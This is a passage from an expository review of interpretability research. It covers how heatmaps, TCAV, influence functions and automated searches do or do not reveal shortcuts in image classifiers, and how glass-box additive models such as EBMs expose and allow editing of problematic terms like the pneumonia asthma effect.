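The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the padding shortcut. SpRAy found it even though nobody had suspected it or named it before the search. However, SpRAy needed many images that contained the shortcut, positioned so that their heatmaps looked alike, and a person who could recognize what those images had in common.

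### The COVID-19 networks

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected shortcuts before they computed any explanation, because those groups had taken COVID-positive X-rays from one source and COVID-negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

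The team trained similar networks on 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from hospitals in Valencia, the networks lost half their predictive performance, and simpler models lost as much. The loss remained when the team counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling didn't explain the drop.

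The researchers used explanations only after this. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers too.

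Direct experiments then confirmed two of these clues. In one pair of X-rays, the researchers swapped the side markers, which multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied its odds by about 700.

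In this case, the general suspicion of a shortcut came before the saliency maps, which turned it into a list of features to test. That list was still valuable, because the patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Valencia data as well. A network that used position could keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals, so the drop in performance there would understate the problem. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing on outside data may not be enough.

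Both investigations relied on interventions to confirm that the highlighted feature mattered. Intervening is easy when the feature is a tag or a marker, which a person can cut out and paste elsewhere, but much harder when it is a difference in image processing that affects every pixel.

### TCAV, step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which starts from a concept that the user names. For example, an engineer might want to know whether "bone spur" influences a model's grade of severe arthritis.

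1. She collects X-rays that show bone spurs and a set of random X-rays. Some of the original experiments used only 30 images for a concept.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations (the numbers that the artificial neurons produce) at one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. She takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the bone spur images. This is the concept activation vector, v, which she scales to length 1.
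5. For each X-ray x of severe arthritis, she computes how fast the network's score for that grade would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v.

The last quantity is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the X-ray, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for severe arthritis. Suppose the layer has just two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one X-ray is (2, −0.5), then S = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so moving the activations towards "bone spur" raises the score. If the gradient for another is (−1, 0.5), then S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the same move lowers it.

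The TCAV score is the share of X-rays in the class for which S is positive. If 90 of 100 severe cases have a positive S, the score is 0.9. An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image would score 1.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

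TCAV has advantages over a heatmap. It describes a whole class instead of one image, and the answer is in the user's own vocabulary.

### Concept vectors that capture something else

The significance test screens out meaningless vectors, but a vector that consistently represents the wrong thing can still pass. When Kim and colleagues used a vector built from pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector evidently represented something about business clothes.

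Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how common this problem is. They studied 148 concepts in ResNet50, a widely used image network. All the concepts were objects, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each one, they first trained an ordinary classifier on the network's activations and collected its false positives, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as containing one. They then trained a second classifier to recognize those false positives, so the second classifier for horses never saw a horse during training.

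It could still find horses. Averaged over all concepts, the ordinary classifiers were right on 81% of new images and the classifiers that had never seen the concept were right on 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

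Some of this overlap may be harmless. A cow that the classifier mistakes for a horse has four legs and a similar shape, and a horse vector should respond somewhat to both. A second test gives stronger evidence of a problem. When the researchers replaced the background of every test image with a random one that did not contain the concept, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. Part of the fall may be because pasted images look unnatural, but only about 16% of the evidence in favour of a concept came from the area that the object occupied.

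The vectors were still of some use. In a TCAV test of the concept "dog", moving towards the dog vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes about 50% of the time. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. Training the vectors on outlines of the objects made them less dependent on the background, but the best of these variants still reached only 61% on the altered images.

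If the engineer's examples of bone spurs come mostly from the hospital with the tag, the "bone spur" vector may partly represent the tag. A network that relies on the tag could then get a high score for "bone spur", making the shortcut look like medical evidence. The classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem if her test images came from the same hospital. Conversely, if all her tagged examples show severe arthritis, the "tag" vector may partly represent the disease, and a sound network would seem to use the tag. She can prevent this second error by pasting the tag onto X-rays chosen at random, but she can't add bone spurs as easily.

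### Planting the shortcut

Success stories can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because people can't report shortcuts they never found. Adebayo and colleagues, whose study introduced the engineer, avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis grade, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

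They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the proportion whose answer changed to the class with the planted signal, which they called the spurious score. They classified networks with a score above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class as normal.

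For the heatmaps, the team used three measures, each of which compares two maps with SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that the faulty and normal networks produce for an image without the signal. High is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual about the faulty network.
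- **False alarm** compares the maps that the two networks produce for an image with the signal. High is bad, because the normal network looks as if it used the signal too. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for a faulty network.

By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hospital tag on knee X-rays:

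| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm (against ideal map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The methods detected the tag better for hands (0.65 to 0.81) and dogs (0.71 to 0.88). False alarms against the ideal map ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and from 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs, although these networks did not use the tag. Guided backpropagation scored highest on both detection and false alarms, which fits its tendency to outline edges.

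The heatmaps did much worse with the blur. No method scored above 0.35 for detection on any task, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A perfect heatmap could still only have highlighted the background, without showing that the blur mattered.

For the hands, the concepts tested with TCAV were the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for the tag and the stripes revealed the faulty network, but those for the blur did not. TCAV also did not wrongly flag the normal networks. When the researchers compared only the six medical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. The test may have missed a real difference, but a user who looked only at those concepts would have had no obvious reason for concern.

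The study also covered influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. If the user asks about a tagged image and the network relies on the tag, more of the listed images have tags. The user still has to pick a tagged image and notice what the listed images share.

### How much do the similarity scores prove?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut, but some of their numbers support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests.

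The cause-for-concern scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four heatmap methods, across all three tasks. The paper's rule of thumb counts this as weak similarity, so the maps from the faulty and normal networks did look different. A low cause-for-concern score is therefore the favourable outcome. The paper also reports that the false alarm scores were higher than the cause-for-concern scores, but this doesn't establish its claim that heatmaps are more prone to false alarms than to revealing a defect.

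A difference between the maps is not enough to help a user, though. Two normal networks trained from different random weights may also produce different maps, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison. The engineer also has only one network. She can't compare its map with one from a normal version, so she would have to recognize from that map alone that something was wrong.

The cause-for-concern measure is also unusually hard to score well on, because it uses only images without the planted signal. A faithful heatmap of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. The users who found the horse tag saw photographs that contained it, and the engineer's own test images would probably contain the hospital tag. Low detection scores on tagged images are therefore better evidence against a heatmap method than any result on untagged ones.

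Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measures. They built artificial explanations for a task with two simple shapes and a planted stripe. Perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and 0.991 for cause-for-concern, while heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. In that setting, ideal and useless explanations got nearly the same scores. The measures may work better on X-rays, where the detection scores varied from 0.13 for the blur to 0.81 for the tag, but a single score does not have a fixed meaning.

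They instead tested whether a classifier could use explanations to identify networks that rely on a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

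With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00 on a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes and between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes. Across the two datasets, its accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.89 with influential training examples and between 0.57 and 0.74 with concept extraction, which reads predefined concepts from a network's activations. The classifier often succeeded even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. With heatmaps of the three-dimensional scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although people could see nothing unusual in them.

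According to the paper's subtitle, some post-hoc explanations "may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations". This is true only in a limited sense. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all relied on the same kind of signal as those in the test. Anyone who could produce such a collection would already know the shortcut. A more convincing test would be to train the classifier on networks with one shortcut and apply it to networks with a different one.

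Even so, the result shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it, which the earlier study might seem to rule out. Cardozo and colleagues also make this point and suggest that researchers look for ways to extract the information. Both papers are compatible with the view that today's explanations are poor tools for people who don't know what to look for.

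### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested this view with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants assessed networks that classify dog breeds, and only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

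| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, faulty network | Warning, normal network | Warning, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

As the paper emphasizes, participants without a warning never conclusively rejected a faulty network. But their median rating of it was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three kinds, and the paper marks these three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's rating stayed at 4, so these explanations made people more doubtful specifically about the faulty network. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

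So the explanations had some effect on people who did not know about the shortcut. Whether that effect was useful depends on what they would have done next, because a hesitant engineer might order more tests and find the problem, or might approve the network anyway. A median rating also can't show whether the hesitant participants had noticed the planted signal or merely found the explanation odd.

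Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating below 3. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty network above the normal one, so the warning alone did not help. TCAV's advantage makes sense because it gives a score for the specific signal being checked. But anyone who can name the signal can also test it directly, as the researchers did to establish which networks were faulty.

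### Letting software do the suspecting

If people can't be expected to think of every shortcut, software might search for candidates. But each existing method needs some information in advance, and the kind of information determines which shortcuts the method can find.

ACE extends TCAV by cutting images into segments, grouping similar segments, and using each group as a concept, so the user doesn't have to name any. This in effect requires the shortcut to be an object with a boundary. Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their planted signals. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

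Other researchers inspect the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one named property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If the sharpness classifier can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, a model could use sharpness as a shortcut. The classifiers revealed both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This approach can only find shortcuts based on properties that researchers chose to test.

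*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a broader tool of this kind, AutoQC, which gives developers statistics on a large collection of X-rays and suggests a subset for people to review. Checks like these can prevent a problem before anyone trains a network. They can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a particular network relies on it.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for unsuspected shortcuts inside vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They train a second system, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a transformer's computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each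 feature feeds into later ones, which gives a map of the network that the researchers call a concept circuit.

To search for shortcuts, the method picks the feature with the most influence on a class and examines the earlier features that feed into it. For each earlier feature, it compares the strength of the connection with how often the two features are active together in images of the class. A strong connection to something that rarely appears with the object suggests a shortcut. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method identified "graffiti" as a shortcut for freight cars and "bird feeder" as one for hummingbirds. Other researchers had already found both shortcuts by other means, so these examples support the method but weren't new discoveries.

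Separate evidence suggests that the circuits reflect how the networks work. When Chen and colleagues neutralized the ten most important features for each of 50 classes, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Neutralizing random features did not lower it. In two other networks, accuracy fell from 76% to 62% and from 70% to 44%.

A flagged feature still needs checking. The researchers note that two features can have a large weight between them without really interacting, especially if they are rarely active together. Rare joint activity is also one of the two criteria for identifying a shortcut. The researchers correct the weights to account for features that don't really interact, but acknowledge that the circuits don't fully capture causal relations and only indirectly reflect attention, a major part of how a transformer works. People still have to interpret the features.

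In another experiment, the researchers neutralized background features in a bird classifier, and its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%. But the method selected those features using training images grouped by water and land backgrounds, so somebody had to know about the shortcut already.

Chen and colleagues describe their search as the first that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. It doesn't need a list of suspected correlations, which is an advance over TCAV and the detectives. But it needs images that show what normally appears with the object, and the researchers combined three public datasets to avoid the bias of any single one.

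That requirement would cause trouble for the engineer if most of her X-rays of severe arthritis came from the hospital with the tag. The tag would then have a strong connection to the grade and appear often with it. The method classifies features with both properties as causal, so it would list the tag among the network's good reasons. To avoid this, she would need X-rays of severe arthritis from hospitals that don't use the tag, which would also let her measure directly how badly the network does without the tag.

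## What does a glass-box model show, and what does it leave to human judgement?

Searching a network for an unsuspected shortcut is hard because nobody can read the network's computation, whereas people can read a glass-box model's. The engineer could, for example, stop using raw images and ask radiologists to fill in a table with a row for each knee and columns for the patient's age, the width of the joint gap, bone spurs and the hospital. She could then train any of several kinds of readable model on the table.

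### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the model checks in order. A made-up list for the knees might read "if the gap is under 2 mm, the arthritis is severe; otherwise, if the X-ray comes from Hospital A, it is severe; otherwise, it is mild". Anyone can see the shortcut in the middle rule. Each rule applies only to patients who matched no earlier rule, so people have to read the list from the top.

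A decision tree also tests one condition at a time, but each result determines which condition it tests next. The path from the top of the tree to the prediction is the explanation. This works only for small models. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) considers a model that adds up the outputs of 200 trees with four levels each, and its logic may span thousands of conditions.

A scoring system gives whole-number points for each finding, such as 3 for a narrow gap and 2 for bone spurs, and compares the total with a threshold. People can add up the points by hand. Lenders use such scorecards to assess credit risk, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that these scorecards have the same form as additive models.

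An additive model replaces the points with curves. Modern versions also include terms for pairs of features:

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features, which a person can view as a heat map. Pair terms are useful when the effect of one feature depends on another, for instance if bone spurs matter more in young patients. The model still can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* gives the example of breast cancer cells, where the size, outline and texture of the nucleus matter in combination.

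For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). In the invented example below, the patient has pneumonia and the outcome is death. Urea is a waste product that doctors measure in the blood.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
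| Age | +0.8 |
| Urea | +0.5 |
| Asthma | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **−1.3** |

A score of −1.3 corresponds to a risk of about 21%. Deleting the asthma term raises the score to −0.7 and the risk to about 33%. The explanation is faithful because these contributions are the terms the model adds up, not estimates from a separate method. But it shows only that the model subtracts 0.6 for asthma, not that asthma protects anyone.

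### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular way to train an additive model with pair terms. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for single features. The software sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. It then trains a very small decision tree that can use only one feature, say age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to the model's curve for age. The next tree uses only the next feature and is trained to predict the remaining errors. Once it has trained a tree for every feature, the software returns to age and repeats the cycle.

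In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used the standard settings, which add 1% of each tree's prediction, allow at most three end points per tree, and run for up to 5,000 rounds. Training stops early if 50 rounds bring no improvement on data held back for checking. The model remains readable even with thousands of trees because all the age trees depend only on age, so they add up to a single curve.

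The software then fits a small tree to the remaining errors for every possible pair, keeps the pairs that reduce the errors most, and trains their grids in the same way. Finally, it shifts each curve and grid so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the amount removed to the constant b. Without this step, the software could add 1 to the age curve and subtract 1 from the urea curve and every prediction would stay the same, so the individual contributions would be arbitrary.

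The rotation through the features also affects the explanation. Ordinary boosting picks whichever feature reduces the errors most, so if two features carry nearly the same information, one may get almost all the credit. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM, says that cycling through the features in tiny steps makes their order irrelevant and reduces the problems that correlated features cause. Correlated features therefore tend to share the credit. The designers chose this approach, and other ways of dividing the credit would fit the data about as well.

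### The asthma term

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which each feature's effect is a straight line.

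A rule-learning system in the same project produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, that care was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

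The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They used logistic regression instead. Asthma lowered the predicted risk in that model too, but a person could change its weight.

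So the readable model was useful even to people considering a black box, because it exposed a pattern in the data that any accurate model could learn. It couldn't show that the networks had learned that pattern.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the original datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and included 46 features such as age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. They used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

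| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pair terms | 0.858 |

The best model had 56 terms, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was again because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care.

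Other curves exposed quirks in the records. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for everyone in that range, and 91% of patients had a 0. The urea curve showed a lower risk for patients without a measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy.

The model did not mark any of its terms as misleading. Its 46 features did not include the treatment that patients received, so it could not separate a protective effect of asthma from the effect of the care given to patients with asthma. Physicians recognized the problem because they knew that asthma is a lung disease and knew how hospitals treat patients who have it. Like the chest tube in an X-ray, the asthma term is acceptable for some purposes. It helps predict who will die under the usual care, but it is dangerous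 to use for deciding who needs that care.

Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but did not report how the repaired model performed. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) made such an edit with a physician, using GAM Changer, a program that lets people redraw a model's curves on screen. They removed the effect of asthma entirely, which they called conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

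The team also edited the age curve. The model assigned patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because the training data included so few of them. The team raised their risk to that of slightly younger patients, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. The edited model newly misclassified two of the 28 affected patients, and both errors were false alarms.

### Were the physicians right about asthma?

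The usual explanation of the asthma term may be incomplete. In *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, Zein and Erzurum (2017) compared 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without it in American hospitals in 2012. All had pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection, and none had a history of smoking. After adjustment for factors including age, income and other illnesses, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for patients with asthma. Their odds of entering intensive care were also 20% lower, so extra intensive care can't easily explain their better survival. Zein and Erzurum suggest that the overactive immune response in asthma may help fight infection.

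*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports a similar difference among people already in intensive care with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. These are raw percentages, and only 125 patients had stable asthma.

Neither study tests what happened in the 1990s data, which came from different hospitals and years. It's also possible that doctors admit people with asthma for milder infections, which would lower both deaths and intensive care use. But all these patients were in hospital, so the findings don't show that it would be safe to send people with asthma home. Deleting the term is still the cautious choice, even if the reason people give for it is only partly correct. A glass-box model can't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same curve.

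### When features can stand in for each other

The asthma term is a definite part of one model, but another model could fit the same data equally well with a different asthma term, because a model can divide an effect among correlated features in many ways.

Suppose each hospital in the engineer's table uses its own make of X-ray machine, so that the two columns carry identical information. If X-rays from Hospital A should add 0.6 to the score, the model could assign all of that to the hospital, assign all of it to the machine, or add 1.0 for the hospital and subtract 0.4 for the machine. All three versions make the same predictions until a hospital buys a different make. Shifting each curve to an average of zero removes only stray constants, so it doesn't settle how to divide the 0.6.

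In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrated a less extreme case with invented data. The outcome depended directly on three features, one of which was almost a copy of the square of a fourth. They trained additive models whose curves were small neural networks. The average error was 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 when the fourth feature replaced the near copy of its square. Someone who saw only the second model would have little reason to suspect that it contained the wrong feature.

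One proposed remedy penalizes correlation between the terms during training. If two features are identical, the penalty keeps one and drops the other arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues also found that terms could become less linearly correlated but keep a nonlinear dependence, so readers still couldn't separate their effects.

The training method can change which effects a glass-box model shows, even when accuracy barely changes. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, used several methods to train additive models on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, to predict who would reoffend. A version of the EBM that picks the most useful feature at each step showed almost no effect of race (AUC 0.745), while a model made of smooth curves, known as splines, showed a strong one (AUC 0.743). The ordinary EBM, which goes through the features in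 turn, also showed a larger effect of race than the first version (AUC 0.743).

A flat curve for race therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores race. Chang and colleagues warn that the effect can appear instead in a correlated feature, such as a postal code, where nobody thinks to look for it. Similarly, the engineer's hospital curve may be flat even though the model depends on where the X-ray came from, if the software assigns the effect to the machine column instead.

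Deleting a suspicious feature can cause this problem. If the engineer sets the hospital term to zero without retraining, the other terms don't change. If she removes the column and retrains, the machine term can take over the whole effect, so the model still uses the shortcut but through a feature that is harder to recognize. Even without retraining, deleting a term removes only that term's share of the effect. In the pneumonia model, deleting the asthma term leaves the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which may reflect the same differences in treatment.

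Training methods also differ in whether they reveal faults in the data. In records of 24,508 intensive care patients, someone had filled in missing values of one lung measurement with the average, 332. The missing values belonged mostly to healthier patients. The EBM's curve revealed the problem by dropping sharply at exactly 332, but the spline model smoothed out the drop.

Not every sharp feature of an EBM is trustworthy, though. The EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to doctors starting stronger treatment at those round numbers. When they later replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that followed a smooth curve, the EBM's curve still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. At least part of the pattern may therefore come from the training method.

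Zhang and colleagues think the best current compromise is to show experts several good models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for doing this with additive models that have few steps in their curves. It approximates the set of all such models that predict nearly as well as the best one, then computes the lowest and highest importance of each feature in that set. If the range for race ran from almost nothing to a large value, it would show that the data don't determine how much a good model relies on race, but it would not show which model to use.

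### Reading thousands of terms

A person can look through 56 terms in an afternoon, but glass-box models can be much larger. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms.

Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to present the whole model. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. They say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. That makes individual predictions manageable, but someone who reads only the largest terms for a few patients can miss a harmful term that affects other people, or a shortcut spread thinly over many terms.

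The pair terms add most of the detail. In the software that Hsiao and colleagues used, each pair is a 30-by-30 grid, so the ten possible pairs of five features have 9,000 cells. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, which promotes a rival kind of model, counts more than 12,000 units to inspect in an EBM with 30 features. That count exaggerates the work, because people can take in a heat map at a glance. But they won't notice every cell with a strange value that way, and one such cell may decide someone's prediction.

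### Causes that are missing from the table

A readable model can also attribute to one feature an effect that belongs to another. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes transparent models that relied heavily on a personnel variable, which was correlated with size but had no causal link to the outcome. The models did well on test data but badly on what-if questions, the kind a manager might ask before changing something. Building a diagram of causes and effects into the training removed personnel from the explanation. But people have to draw the diagram, and any mistakes in it will carry over to the model.

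If the real cause isn't in the table, someone can try to measure it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that retraining the pneumonia model with a suitable added feature closely correlated with asthma would probably make it show that asthma raises the risk. This again relies on a person to think of the missing feature.

The alternative is to edit the model by hand, but a study by Hsiao and colleagues shows that this can have drawbacks. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 earthquake. The five features were groundwater depth, shaking strength, elevation, distance to a river and slope.

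The model lowered its predicted risk where the groundwater was less than 0.7 metres down. This is the opposite of what we would expect physically, because soil has to be wet to lose its strength in this way. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had slid at just two of them. The model also lowered its predicted risk where very strong shaking was combined with shallow water. The researchers suspect that the type of soil, which wasn't in the table, had kept these sites stable.

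They replaced the curves for groundwater and shaking with smooth curves that only rise or only fall, fitted to the parts of the originals they trusted. They drew a single step for distance to the river. They also replaced the parts of the related grids that differed most from these new curves. They left elevation alone because its physical meaning was unclear, even though the combination of elevation and shaking was the original model's most important term.

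| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False positives (share of all test sites) | 6.9% | 12.2% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the 109 was for a site close to a river, where the ground had shaken hard but had not slid. The original model got it right, using a term that subtracted 3.7 from the score for the combination of a nearby river and strong shaking. The edited model instead added 3.2 and got it wrong. Hsiao and colleagues defend the edit by arguing that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason.

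That defence is reasonable if the model will be used in places with different soil. In Christchurch, the odd term may have been a rough substitute for the missing soil data, in which case deleting it removed useful information. All the test sites came from the same earthquake, so the lower scores can't show which model would do better elsewhere. Editing the asthma term raises the same problem. If the test patients with asthma also received extra care, a model that ignores their better survival will probably score slightly worse, even if it is safer to use.

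The study also weakens the common argument that glass-box models reveal problems that post-hoc explanations miss. When Hsiao and colleagues applied SHAP to two black-box models of the same data, it showed the same implausible effect of strong shaking, which in this case was enough to raise the suspicion. The EBM's advantage was that the researchers could find the exact curves and cells responsible and change them.

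### Who decides what to edit?

Applied papers now routinely propose editing the model. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) edits an EBM that detects a type of storm cloud in satellite images, to control which combinations of features count as a detection. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends first training the most accurate EBM and then adding or removing terms on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

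Such advice depends on values as well as knowledge. Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's predicted risk fell when blood pressure was very low, so the physician on the team raised the predicted risk for very low readings. Many of those readings were probably measurement errors, so the edit would cause some false alarms, but the physician preferred these to missing a sick child. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite kind of edit in a model for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger.

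People who see the same model can disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. It gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly lower score than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such applicants may have no experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One argued that other features already covered experience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another of the five left the pattern in place, and another wanted to ask a finance expert before changing it.

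Some of the participants already edited models at work for a different reason. When a lender has to give reasons for refusing a loan, a strange pattern in the model can produce reasons that make no sense to the applicant. Editing the pattern makes the explanation more plausible, and the explanation remains faithful because the model has changed with it. But the edit may also remove something true that the experts didn't expect. GAM Changer records every edit and lets users explain it, so a later reader can at least see which curves people changed.

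## Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

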